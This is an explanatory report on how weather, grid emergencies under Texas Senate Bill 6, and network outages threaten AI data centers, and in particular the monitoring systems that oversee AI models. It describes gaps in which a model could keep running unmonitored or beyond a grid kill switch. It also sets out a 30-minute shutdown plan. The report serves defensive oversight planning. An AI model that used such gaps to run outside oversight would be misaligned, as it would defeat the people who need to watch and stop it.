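A site in that position has only the water in its own tanks. The 100-megawatt site uses 4,800 cubic meters a day, so a 1,000-cubic-meter tank would last five hours. That is probably enough time to save a training run and move some users' requests to other regions, if they have room, but it is too short to set up monitoring somewhere new. A month's supply would be 144,000 cubic meters, and Han and colleagues consider storage on that scale costly and difficult.

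Monitoring servers that need one megawatt could run on the same 1,000-cubic-meter tank for about three weeks. They could also use dry coolers all year, since the extra electricity for one megawatt is small. Either way, they would need their own cooling loop, because on a shared loop they would overheat at the same time as the servers that run the model.

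## Where data centers are built: the risk assessments of 2026

A data center's location largely determines how much heat, flooding and water shortage it will face. In June 2026, two companies that sell climate risk data assessed these locations. First Street estimated that 79% of the world's data center capacity is in markets with an elevated risk of flood, wind or wildfire, while XDI rated about 6% of planned data centers as high risk. Both results can be true because First Street counted all capacity in risky markets, while XDI counted only the buildings it expects weather to damage badly.

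### How developers choose a site

Developers used to choose sites mainly for space and good connections to their customers. Energy and resilience have since become more important, according to the World Economic Forum's *The $3.3 trillion climate question* (2025). For a large AI campus, power is often the hardest thing to secure, because many other projects are also waiting for a grid connection. Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centers for OpenAI, has seven sites in the United States. At least three will burn natural gas on site to avoid the wait, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements.

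Meta is building its largest campus in Richland Parish, in rural northeastern Louisiana, where several of these reasons applied. The Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth* mentions cheap land, access to power, and a utility willing to build what the site needs. Louisiana also rewrote zoning laws and created a sales tax exemption for data centers built before 2029.

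Permits can also determine where data centers are built. Texas regulators let AI data centers start up hundreds of new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review (Simon 2026, *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries*). xAI placed gas turbines for a Memphis campus just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*).

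Speed matters to developers because an idle data center wastes so much money. *Data center risks right now* (2026), from the insurer Zurich North America, estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data center costs $900 million to $1.5 billion for the land, building, power and cooling, plus $2.5 billion or more for the computers. If the total is $3.7 billion and the site stays useful for five years, each month that the finished site stands idle wastes roughly $62 million. The true figure is somewhat lower because the building will outlast its chips, but few weather risks look that expensive to a developer trying to open quickly.

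Most developers want the same things in a site, so they often build in the same places. Abilene, Texas, is the clearest example. OpenAI uses a campus there with a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, and another developer is building a 2-gigawatt campus for OpenAI just across the county line. When OpenAI dropped a plan to expand in Abilene, Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. If all three are finished, one ice storm could hit about 4 gigawatts of data centers. Texas has at least 248 planned data center projects (Fortune, 2026), and most of the state shares one grid.

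### What the 79% and the 6% measure

The table compares the methods in First Street's *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026) and XDI's *Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk and Resilience* (2026).

| | First Street | XDI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Computing capacity in 97 markets, such as London or Virginia | 2,595 planned data centers |
| Hazards | Acute: flood, wind, wildfire. Chronic: heat, drought | Eleven, including several kinds of flooding, wind, forest fire and landslide. Heat has a separate score |
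| Threshold | Acute: at least 7.5% of the area flooded, or average maximum winds of 55 mph. Chronic: 50 days a year above 90°F (32°C), or 15 weeks of drought in a row | Yearly damage of at least 1% of the cost of replacing the building |
| Construction | Not part of the score | Low resilience, with a second run for advanced resilience |
| Climate scenario | None given | Conditions in 2026, then high emissions up to 2100 |
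| Result | 79% of capacity over an acute threshold, 54% over a chronic one | 154 sites (5.9%) at high risk |

Once a market crosses a threshold, First Street counts all the capacity in it. If 8% of a city would flood to a depth of more than 10 centimeters, every data center in the city counts, including those on dry ground. First Street doesn't specify how rare a flood it means, and it gives no threshold for wildfire. Its wind threshold is 55 mph, well below the 74 mph at which hurricane winds start. Winds of 55 mph rarely damage a concrete data center, but they can bring down trees and power lines.

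XDI estimates each building's average annual damage as a share of its value. A flood that comes once in 100 years and destroys 30% of a building's value causes average damage of 0.3% a year (1% × 30%), which XDI rates as moderate. To reach the 1% threshold, that flood would have to destroy the whole building, or a smaller flood causing 10% damage would have to come every ten years.

A market might have 100 equally large data centers, eight of them in the part that floods, with yearly damage reaching 1% at two of those eight. First Street would count all 100, and XDI would count two.

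XDI's figure also leaves out the servers, which Zurich estimates make up at least 60% of the cost of an AI data center. For a building worth $1.2 billion, annual damage of 1% comes to $12 million. Considering only damage to the building, a developer might reasonably accept a high-risk site if it were available sooner, because five years of damage would cost about as much as a one-month delay in opening. That comparison excludes ruined computers and lost business.

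Developers rarely publish their engineering plans, so XDI modeled each site with both weak and strong construction. Strong construction reduced the share of sites at high risk from 4% to 1% in the United States and from 20% to 11% in Southeast Asia. The 6% figure is therefore based on weaker construction than many developers will use.

XDI's figure for 2026 does not depend on a forecast. The high-emissions scenario affects only its later figures, such as a near quadrupling of average damage risk in Europe by 2100. In 2025, XDI rated 6.25% of nearly 9,000 existing and planned data centers as high risk, according to DataCenterNews. The comparison with 2026 is rough because XDI has since added hazards, but there is no sign that developers are now choosing safer places.

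### Interruptions without damage

A data center can stop running without any damage to the building, and for AI oversight, interruptions matter more than repair costs. XDI's results look much worse for interruptions than for damage. In Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Spain, it rated at least 75% of planned sites at high risk of interruptions from heat. A site gets this rating if heat would cause more than about 1.6 hours of downtime a year, the limit under the Uptime Institute's stricter standards.

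XDI also modeled 138 existing and planned European data centers together with the power lines, roads, suppliers and regional economies they depend on. Including these dependencies increased the expected loss of working time tenfold, to an average of nearly 2%, or about seven days a year. That figure is hard to believe if it describes present conditions, because about half of the operators in Uptime's surveys had no impactful outage in three years. Some of the modeled loss may come from trouble at suppliers that would not stop any servers. It is still plausible that these dependencies add to the expected loss, because data centers in New York, Asheville and Houston all had trouble in storms that left their servers undamaged.

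First Street's global averages have a different weakness, which shows up in its regional figures:

| Region | Capacity over an acute threshold | Capacity over a chronic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 86% | 50% |
| Asia-Pacific | 60% | 89% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 25% | 46% |
| World | 79% | 54% |

These shares average out to the world figures only if the Americas hold about 82% of the capacity, Asia-Pacific 11%, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa 7%:

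0.86 × 0.82 + 0.60 × 0.11 + 0.25 × 0.07 ≈ 0.79

0.50 × 0.82 + 0.89 × 0.11 + 0.46 × 0.07 ≈ 0.54

Seven percent seems low for a region that includes London, Dublin and Frankfurt. Either First Street's list of markets leans heavily toward the Americas, or one of the percentages is wrong. The report has at least one error elsewhere: it gives the world's data center capacity as about 114 megawatts, but the unit must be gigawatts. The 79% is best treated as a figure for American markets.

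The share of data centers counted as at risk depends heavily on the threshold. Fortune cites a Guardian analysis that found 517 of 809 planned US data centers (64%) in areas that had drought warnings in the past year. That test is much looser than First Street's, which requires 15 consecutive weeks of drought, because even a short warning counts.

First Street and XDI both sell climate risk data, so they have a commercial reason to report large risks. First Street argues that investors underprice climate risk, and XDI recommends closer study of risky locations, and both conclusions create demand for their data. The numbers may still be right, but neither report checks its ratings against a record of past outages. First Street describes its thresholds as "validated" levels associated with disruption but doesn't show the validation.

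### Why London ranks as safe

First Street ranks London as the second least risky of its 97 markets, after Stockholm, but its main example of how heat can affect data centers is the London outages of July 2022.

The ranking makes more sense given that First Street measures heat by counting days above 90°F (32°C). London has few of them, but the cooling units at Guy's Hospital had a design limit of 32°C, so a single day far above it was enough to stop them. A site in Dubai may have 150 such days and cope because its engineers planned for them. A count of hot days doesn't measure how far an extreme day exceeds the equipment's limit, which was the danger in London.

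XDI defines extreme heat relative to each place's normal climate, which should make it better at finding places like London. Surprisingly, this definition also gives all the planned sites in Utah, Wyoming, Nevada and Montana extremely high scores for heat interruptions, while leaving Texas out of XDI's 30 worst states and provinces. This could mean that Texan buildings and grids are ready for heat, or that the model gives too much weight to unusual weather in cool places.

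The two companies also disagree about particular places:

| Place | First Street's rank | XDI's high-risk sites, weak construction |
|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | Riskiest | 0 of 18 in Malaysia |
| Marseille, France | 4th riskiest | 10 of 38 in France |
| Copenhagen, Denmark | 3rd least risky | 1 of 5 in the capital region |
| Amsterdam, Netherlands | 7th least risky | 3 of 9 in the surrounding province |

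The results differ partly because First Street's rank includes heat, which XDI's damage score leaves out, although XDI does rate the risk of heat interruptions in Malaysia as high. The small number of sites in some regions also contributes. Only five sites are planned around Copenhagen, so one building on low ground is enough to put the region at 20%. Strong construction would bring the Copenhagen and Amsterdam regions down to zero.

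A market score is useful for assessing conditions that nearby buildings have in common, such as the grid, the water supply, the roads and the chance of a heat wave. It can't show whether a particular building's fuel pumps are in the basement, as they were at Datagram during Hurricane Sandy, or whether its condensers draw in their own exhaust, as they did at St Thomas' Hospital.

An insurer covering 50 data centers in a market can still use the score, since the differences between buildings partly average out. An AI company with one monitoring site doesn't get that averaging, so it needs an engineer to walk through the building, ideally in hot weather.

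### American sites and insurers' losses

*AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk*, an academic study by Esparza, Li and colleagues (2025), covers existing American data centers in more detail. The researchers matched 2,660 of them with a federal index of natural hazard risk and with records of power outages from 2014 to 2022. They looked for hot spots, which are high-risk neighborhoods surrounded by others like them, and cold spots, which are low-risk neighborhoods surrounded by other low-risk ones.

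| Hazard | Data centers in hot spots | Data centers in cold spots |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 913 (34%) | 1,157 (43%) |
| Tornado | 793 (30%) | 713 (27%) |
| Wildfire | 275 (10%) | 1,187 (45%) |
| River flooding | 259 (10%) | 652 (25%) |
| Coastal flooding | 251 (9%) | 1,198 (45%) |
| Frequent power outages | 502 (19%) | 448 (17%) |

For all of these hazards except tornadoes and frequent power outages, more data centers are in cold spots than in hot spots. About 10% of the data centers are in places with both a high hurricane risk and frequent power outages, where a storm is most likely to force them to run on generators.

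The federal index the study uses estimates losses to everything in a neighborhood, so an area can score high partly because it has many expensive buildings. The study also leaves out heat and drought, so its results can't be compared directly with First Street's 54%.

Esparza and colleagues also searched for the safest places to build. Koochiching County in Minnesota and Schoolcraft and Houghton counties in Michigan scored best. None of the 15 counties they recommended had a data center. The score doesn't include grid capacity, fiber or taxes, and these counties probably lack some of what developers look for first.

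Insurance claims record actual losses, but only on insured projects. Severe weather has been the leading cause of loss in Zurich's US data center construction portfolio for three years, after previously ranking outside the top three. In 2025 a tornado at a data center site was one of the leading causes of loss in its construction business. Zurich links this to a shift in where data centers are built. In 2026, 64% of the capacity under construction is outside traditional hubs such as northern Virginia, in places including West Texas, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Ohio. Land is easier to find there, but tornadoes, hail and high winds threaten large roofs and outdoor cooling equipment.

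Zurich's report draws on more than 500 projects over five years, according to the construction magazine ENR. That is a good base, but a half-finished building is easier to damage than a working one, so losses during construction are a poor guide to outages. The average value of a data center project that Zurich insures also rose from about $150 million to $3 billion in five years, so one tornado could determine which cause of loss ranks first.

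But a rival insurer, Allianz Commercial (2026), examined claims from across the industry and found that fire accounted for well over half of about $800 million in losses, with natural catastrophes second. Water damage was the most frequent cause of claims, but it can come from a burst pipe as easily as from a storm. The sample was 221 claims, according to Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Boom Fuels Rising Fire, Water And Business Interruption Losses* (2026). Weather is clearly a major cause of insured losses, but Zurich's finding doesn't show that it is the main danger to data centers in general.

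### The largest AI campuses

The assessments cover data centers of all kinds, only a few of which run frontier models. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing power, and the five largest account for 28% of it.

| Campus | Location | Owner of the chips | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW |
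| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Near Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW |

The largest site by planned capacity in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the actual order could easily be different.

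Some AI companies run their models on chips that another firm owns. Anthropic, for example, uses Colossus 2 as well as New Carlisle, and OpenAI uses Abilene. These companies depend on another firm's decisions about frost protection and backup power, as zColo depended on Equinix for cooling after Hurricane Sandy.

All five campuses are inland, where storm surge can't reach them but tornadoes and ice storms can. In September 2026 a tornado touched down a few miles from a data center near Amarillo, in northern Texas (AccuWeather, *Texas tornado twists just miles from Google data center*, 2026).

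In early 2026, winter weather affected some of the liquid-cooling machinery at the Stargate campus in Abilene and took data center buildings offline for days, according to unnamed people cited by Insurance Journal (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that only two buildings were operating that winter, with about 206 megawatts of computing power. Tom's Hardware reports that these two were running both training and inference. This is probably the clearest public case of weather stopping computers that a frontier AI company was using. There is no public evidence that the outage affected the monitoring of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had computing capacity elsewhere.

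The campus also faces hazards in summer. Its closed-loop cooling needs extra electricity on hot days. A storm with winds near 80 mph cut power across the Abilene area in the summer of 2026, according to KEAN 105's *From Trampolines To Rooftops, An 80 Mph Storm Reshaped Yards Across Abilene* (2026). Oracle (2025) describes the Texas grid as the campus's main source of power, with gas turbines instead of diesel generators for backup. A diesel generator can run on fuel stored on site, but a gas turbine usually needs a working pipeline, which severe cold can also disrupt.

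Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is not running yet. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 2,064 megawatts of computing power there by the end of 2029, more than any campus has today. The ice storm of 24 and 25 January 2026 would have been its first severe test. Richland Parish had an inch of freezing rain, the most of any parish listed in the Louisiana Office of State Climatology's *Louisiana Weekly Climate Summary* (2026).

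The local utility, Entergy, places the parish in the corridor hit hardest by a storm that cut power to about 171,200 of its customers. According to Entergy Louisiana's *2026 Winter storm response* (2026), the storm damaged more than 1,000 poles in Louisiana, and repairs lasted until 4 February. The northern parishes also had widespread water outages (Office of Senator Bill Cassidy's *Cassidy, Louisiana Delegation Call for Support of Disaster Declaration* (2026)).

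Entergy plans to build two gas power plants next to the campus by the end of 2028, with a combined capacity of 1,508 megawatts. They would shorten the power lines to the servers, so fewer poles could fail, but they would not keep the roads open. The storm brought Interstate 20, the main highway through the area, to a standstill in places, which would have made it hard for relief staff to reach a data center.

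XDI rates 4 of 12 planned sites in Louisiana as high risk if the data centers are weakly built, mainly because of river flooding. None would be high risk with strong construction. XDI's public tables don't identify the sites, so they don't show how Meta's campus scored.

Ice shut down buildings at one of these campuses and hit the area around the other, but First Street, XDI, and Esparza and colleagues all left ice storms out of their assessments. XDI's freeze-thaw category covers only the cracking of materials such as concrete and brick. XDI also excludes grass fires, a serious hazard in the open country of West Texas. A data center could therefore score well in all three assessments and still lose its cooling in the first hard winter.

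### Spreading out, and what the records leave out

One advantage of the move away from the old hubs is that the same storm rarely stops sites that are far apart. Suppose weather stops each of two data centers in 2% of years. If their weather is unrelated, both will stop in the same year about once in 2,500 years (2% × 2% = 0.04%). If they are next to each other and half of each one's stoppages come from storms that stop both, both will stop in the same year about once a century.

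Insurers worry about this because one storm over several campuses would bring many large claims at once. Zurich wants discipline about how much insured value builds up in one area. That requires knowing where data centers are, but insurers may rely on incomplete or inconsistent location records, according to Verisk's *New resource provides building-level information*, which announces a database that Verisk sells.

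A backup data center has to be far enough from the primary site that a single event is unlikely to disable both. In March 2026 Iranian drone strikes damaged AWS data centers in both the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The cause wasn't weather, but a customer who kept a backup in one country for systems in the other could have lost both. AWS recommended that customers move their work to other regions. The planned OpenAI campuses on either side of the Abilene county line are much closer together, so they would be even worse backups for each other in an ice storm.

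A company that spreads out its model but not its monitoring risks running the model unmonitored. If both are at one site that weather stops in 2% of years, they stop together. If the company adds copies of the model at four distant sites but leaves the monitoring where it was, the model will run unmonitored at some point in about 2% of years. A second monitoring site with the same risk but unrelated weather would reduce that to 0.04%.

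The main objection to building in new areas is that their hazards are less well known. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 years of records (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), so a developer could find no disasters in those records and still be building in a place with a serious hazard.

The records also have gaps. Instruments froze at several weather stations during the January 2026 ice storm (National Weather Service, 2026), so some wind speed readings are missing from the days when they would have been most useful. Esparza and colleagues had outage data only for whole counties. Where data were missing, they used averages from neighboring areas, which could hide a weak local grid.

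Researchers can partly make up for sparse local records by combining records from across a region. A tornado that hits one Texas county and misses the next is evidence about the risk in both. Combining records helps less with new equipment, because very large liquid-cooled AI campuses have been running for only a year or two, and few have been through a severe winter storm.

Even long temperature records don't guarantee that a risk assessment will anticipate extreme heat. Britain has some of the longest in the world, and the heat of July 2022 exceeded anything in them. An AI company can guard against such surprises by running its monitoring in a place with different weather and a different grid from the model. OpenAI could do this within Stargate, which has sites under construction in Texas, Michigan and Wisconsin, but Epoch AI does not expect the two northern sites to be complete until late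 2028.

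## Texas: cutting off data centers in a grid emergency

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri left millions of Texas households without power for days, and at least 246 people died. Some industrial sites kept power during the storm, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which lets utilities cut off large data centers when the grid runs short of power.

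Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment. If power plants fail while demand stays high, the remaining plants can shut down one after another until the whole grid goes dark. To prevent this, the grid operator orders utilities to cut off some customers, which is called load shedding. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves about 90% of the state's demand. In 2021, utilities on that grid mostly cut off homes and small businesses. An executive at the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the law should stop large customers from "drinking the milkshake of all other Texas power customers".

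The number of such customers is growing quickly. By July 2026 developers had asked ERCOT to connect projects totaling 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers, according to Power Magazine (2026). The grid's record demand, set the same month, is 91 gigawatts. Developers will never build many of these projects, because they often file the same request in several places.

### What Senate Bill 6 allows

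The law, Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, creates four separate ways to reduce a data center's use of the grid:

| Measure | Sites it covers | When it applies | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Customers connected at transmission voltage after 2025, except critical ones | While utilities are cutting off customers | None specified. The utility consults the customer if feasible |
| Order to use backup generators or cut demand | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts whose backup covers at least half their demand | After ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | "Reasonable notice" |
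| Conditions on sharing a connection with an existing power plant | New sites above the same threshold | In emergencies, as the regulator decides case by case | Set case by case |
| Paid, voluntary cuts | Sites of at least 75 megawatts | When ERCOT expects an emergency | At least 24 hours |

The 24 hours' notice applies only to sites that volunteer. Data center companies had lobbied for that much warning before any cut, but other sites may get far less.

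Accounts of the law differ on whether the 75-megawatt threshold also applies to load shedding. Utility Dive reports that it does, but the subsection on load shedding doesn't mention it, and Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* interprets the duty as covering every non-critical customer at transmission voltage, the high voltage used on long-distance lines. Either way, the duty doesn't apply to sites that connected before 2026. A small building that only houses monitoring servers would normally connect at a lower voltage, so it would face the same risk of losing power in a blackout as any other local business.

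Texas has put only parts of the law into practice. The state's Public Utility Commission adopted its rule on shared connections in spring 2026, and the Texas Register (2026) published it in April. ERCOT has 120 days to study each proposal, and the commission then has 60 days to decide. Butler (2026), in *ERCOT Operations*, describes software that ERCOT was building to send out the orders. The first version, planned for June 2026, covers only sites that share a connection with a power plant. A later version is due to add sites with large backup generators.

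The commission has since given ERCOT another reason to disconnect a data center. It voted 5–0 to require large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances, because many sites disconnecting at once can destabilize the grid (E&E News, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). If ERCOT thinks a site poses an imminent risk, it can keep that site disconnected until the owner proves the site complies (Utility Dive).

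### The Crusoe order

The commission first applied the rules on shared connections to a campus called Goodnight, in the Texas Panhandle. Its developer, Crusoe, also developed OpenAI's campus in Abilene. Crusoe wanted two groups of buildings at Goodnight, needing 265 and 260 megawatts, to share a grid connection with a 265.5-megawatt wind farm.

The commission approved the first group by a 5–0 vote in April 2026 (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*). It approved the second in late July, on the condition that the site can stop drawing grid power entirely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. Construction Dive reports that a physical breaker must cut the connection if necessary. The site gets no payment for this. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' advance notice "when practicable", so the owner can't count on more than 30 minutes.

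Crusoe and its partners argued that the second group should be exempt because switching off the first already freed as much power as the wind farm could produce. If the wind farm is producing 200 megawatts and both groups are running, the campus takes 325 megawatts from the grid. If only the first group stops, the second uses all the wind power and still takes 60 megawatts from the grid. If both stop, all 200 megawatts of wind power go to the grid.

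The companies' arithmetic was right, but the second group would still have been using the grid in an emergency. ERCOT also worried that the precedent would let developers attach huge data centers to small power plants, leaving ERCOT unable to cut off most of their demand, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026).

Crusoe also objected that it needed at least an hour to avoid "cascading hardware failures across server clusters" and the loss of work it could not recover, according to Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co-location test case*. The commission answered that the grid's needs override such concerns. It treated the risk as one that developers accept voluntarily in return for a faster connection, and did not settle how much damage there would be.

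Thirty minutes is probably tight but feasible for a prepared team. Google needed 38 minutes to switch off its Paris building after learning of the fire brigade's order in 2023. ERCOT already pays some customers to cut their demand within 10 or 30 minutes. But those customers volunteer, and their equipment may be easier to stop.

Latitude Media reports that a site can also comply by switching to backup power and keeping its servers running, as long as the wind farm's whole output goes to the grid. An analyst quoted by Construction Dive concluded that this kind of site now essentially needs enough backup to carry its full load without the grid for some time, but called that an "untested assumption".

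### What the Goodnight campus runs

The second group of buildings was still under construction when the commission ruled, so the order did not affect any working AI model there. Baxtel's directory entry *Crusoe* lists one of the group's two buildings as planned for 2027. Epoch AI projects that Goodnight will have about 1,006 megawatts of power for computing once all six buildings are running, which would make it about as large as Anthropic's Indiana campus is now.

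Google is developing the campus with Crusoe, which has agreed to sell Google the project, according to New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*. Google will probably use the campus for AI, but there is no public record of which models will run there or whether the servers will handle training, users' requests or monitoring.

The campus's backup power is also uncertain. A planned gas plant on the site would back up the second group and supply two more buildings that would not use the grid at all. In September 2026 Texas paused state permits for data center projects, including the plant's air permit. If the second group opens without that plant or other backup, an emergency instruction would shut its servers down.

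### Winter Storm Fern

In late January 2026, Winter Storm Fern left more than a million people without power, mostly in the Southeast. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorized ERCOT, PJM and the utility Duke Energy to tell data centers and other large customers to turn on their backup generators. Wright estimated that such generators could produce 35 gigawatts, Luke and Harrison (2026) report in *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm*, but they do not say how many sites were told to turn theirs on.

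When data centers switch to backup generators, they free up grid power for other customers, but only those whose power lines are intact can use it. More than 230,000 customers in Nashville lost power because ice and wind had brought down lines, so spare electricity could not have reached them.

The authorization covered Texas, the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Southeast during the same storm. An AI company that planned to move its work from Texas to Virginia could have found both grids short of power.

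### Disconnected but still running

Texas authorities can now cut grid power to some AI sites at half an hour's notice during a grid emergency. Tsveklova and Jamison (2025), in *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules for Data Centers*, call the mechanism an effective "kill switch" but note that it works only in emergencies that require load shedding. Authorities therefore can't use it to stop a dangerous model when the grid is operating normally. The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, concerns dangers from AI itself.

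A data center with backup power can keep running after it is disconnected from the grid in an emergency. If it has enough generators for all its servers, the model keeps running until the fuel runs out. If the generators cover only half the demand, the operator has to choose which half of the servers to keep on. Disconnection would not affect a building that runs entirely on its own gas plant. Copies of the model in other states would also keep running.

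Generators can also create a dangerous situation in which the model keeps running without oversight. In an emergency like the one in 2021, the data center may have power while the on-call engineers are at home without electricity or internet. The company could avoid this by handing on-call duty to staff outside Texas as soon as ERCOT issues its first warning.

### A 30-minute notice

No AI site is publicly known to have received a 30-minute disconnection order, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose a site without backup generators trains one model, runs another for users, and also monitors that second model's copies in other regions. A safe order of work might be:

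| Minutes after the instruction | What staff or software do |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Confirm that the instruction is genuine, alert the incident team, and stop AI agents from starting new tasks |
| 3–8 | Hand monitoring over to a standby system in another region and check that it is reading live logs |
| 8–18 | Move users' requests in steps, sending no more than the standby system can monitor |
| 8–20 | Save the training run to disks on the site |
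| 20–27 | Record the agents' unfinished tasks, then shut down the model's servers |
| 27–29 | Send the last logs and switch off the local monitoring |
| 30 | The breaker opens |

Monitoring moves first, but the local monitoring servers are the last to switch off. Customers' complaints will push staff toward the opposite order.

The network link sets a hard limit on what staff can move. A link of 100 gigabits per second can carry at most

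100 × 1,800 seconds ÷ 8 = 22,500 gigabytes

or 22.5 terabytes, in half an hour. If the monitoring system needs 50 terabytes of past logs, copying them would take 67 minutes, more than twice the time available. The training run should not compete for the same link. Its saved progress will survive on local disks without power, and the company can collect it when the grid recovers.

If staff leave monitoring until last, they finish moving users' requests at minute 15, deal with the training run, and start copying the 50 terabytes of logs at minute 20. When the breaker opens at minute 30, they have copied 7.5 terabytes, and the other 85% of the logs are on servers with no power. Until then, the old monitoring system may still be able to read what the model is doing in its new region. Afterward, nothing monitors the model until someone starts a new system.

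Even a new system would lack most of the history, so it might catch a single dangerous request but would probably miss an agent that had spread a harmful task across many small steps over the previous week. That gap would last until power returned, which took days for many Texans in 2021.

The company can solve most of this before an emergency by continuously copying its logs to another region, so that only the last few seconds remain to be sent. It can also set the software to refuse users' requests, rather than move them, if the standby monitoring isn't working by minute 15. The company would also have to pause the copies already running in other regions if they depended on the Texas monitoring.

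### Should oversight count as critical load?

Senate Bill 6 exempts critical natural gas facilities from its load-shedding duty, as well as industrial customers where an interruption would endanger life or safety on their own premises. A chemical plant might qualify, but monitoring servers almost certainly would not, because any harm from losing them would come from what a model did somewhere else. Data centers that host hospital or emergency systems have a similar problem, and Inside Climate News reports concern that utilities could disconnect them too.

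Texas could change the definition. The exemption for gas facilities is a useful precedent, since cutting their power can leave distant power plants without fuel. If a Texas site monitors AI agents across the country, losing it could also cause harm far away. Protecting a one-megawatt monitoring system would take far less electricity than protecting a whole 260-megawatt site. By Butler's figures, one megawatt supplies about 250 homes at peak demand, so the whole site uses as much as 65,000 homes.

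But a utility can't see what a server is doing. It cuts power to a building or a line, so it could protect the monitoring alone only if those servers had their own connection. Without separate wiring and regular inspections, a company could label a large part of its site as oversight and keep its model running while nearby homes lost power. Senate Bill 6 was meant to prevent this. Critical status also wouldn't help if ice brought down the power line.

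The stronger case is for requiring AI companies to provide backup power for their oversight systems instead of exempting them from load shedding. Texas already uses backup power to protect more urgent services. In May 2026, *PUC of Texas Adopts Rule for Texas Backup Power Package Program* (Public Utility Commission of Texas, 2026) announced funding for backup power at hospitals, nursing homes and water utilities. A company that can build a large AI campus can pay for its own backup power without such funding.

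An exemption would make more sense for a shared facility that several companies or a public agency relied on for incident response, if it had no practical way to move its work. Even then, it should have to show that it had its own generator and a tested standby site before taking priority over people's heating.

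## Monitoring and incident response in the AI company outages of July and September 2026

No public evidence links either of these outages to weather. OpenAI blamed a network maintenance error for its outage of 23 July 2026, and the companies whose services failed on 3 September explained little. But a flood or an order to disconnect from the grid could also take an AI company's region or campus offline, and these outages provide the best public record of how such a loss affects frontier models and their safety checks.

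In late May 2026, a severe thunderstorm cut utility power to Microsoft's West US 2 region, and Microsoft treated the failure as region-wide until staff could inspect the buildings, according to IsDown's *Multi Service degradation in West US 2* (2026). Responsive's *Azure Multi-Service Degradation in West US 2 Region* (2026) lists monitoring among the affected services, along with computing, storage and networking.

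### 23 July: a region cut off from the network

According to OpenAI (2026), its outage began when an infrastructure provider removed the network routes that carried traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI doesn't name the provider, but it was very probably Microsoft, whose West US region lost its outside connections that morning. Barua (2026) reports in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* that Microsoft's failure began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time and that its network repair ended at 11:26 a.m. OpenAI gives the same two times and also blames maintenance software that included too many devices.

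According to Microsoft's review of the failure, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), the repair of a single device in the optical equipment that sends data over fiber cut off a region. Before such a repair, software identifies which equipment will be affected. This time, a defect made the software include every optical device carrying traffic out of one data center.

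A safety check should have caught the mistake by confirming that at least one of two redundant paths would stay open, but it examined each device separately. Similarly, if an island has two bridges, a check that considers them one at a time will approve closing both, because closing either one is safe while the other is open.

Microsoft also had software to undo such changes automatically. It detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them, but the attempts failed because they relied on the connection that had been lost. An order to stop an AI model would fail in the same way if it were sent over the broken network. A separate link to the site, such as a satellite connection used only for emergency commands, would avoid this.

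Engineers needed three hours to find the cause and start reversing the change, partly because the physical links still looked healthy. These were the main events, in Pacific time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:44 a.m. | The routes disappear, and OpenAI's users start to get errors |
| 8:36 a.m. | OpenAI opens a public incident |
| 8:49 a.m. | OpenAI's engineers begin moving traffic away from the region |
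| 10:45 a.m. | Microsoft starts to reverse the maintenance change |
| 11:16 a.m. | OpenAI's services begin to recover |
| 11:26 a.m. | The region has its network connection back |
| 12:41 p.m. | Microsoft declares all its services recovered |
| 2:26 p.m. | OpenAI's services have recovered |

BTW Media counted 18 affected components on OpenAI's status page, covering ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex, and the API through which other companies use OpenAI's models. The number of users or requests affected is not public.

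OpenAI took much longer to recover than Microsoft because of a second failure. The provider has automated protection against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a service with traffic. After the first recovery, this protection switched on in additional regions and dropped traffic there. OpenAI doesn't explain what triggered it, but rerouted traffic and repeated requests can resemble an attack. Engineers had to ask the provider to lift the protection for critical systems.

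After a hurricane, the same thing could happen to a company that had moved its model and monitoring to a dry region hundreds of miles away, because the provider's reaction to the sudden traffic might still affect that region.

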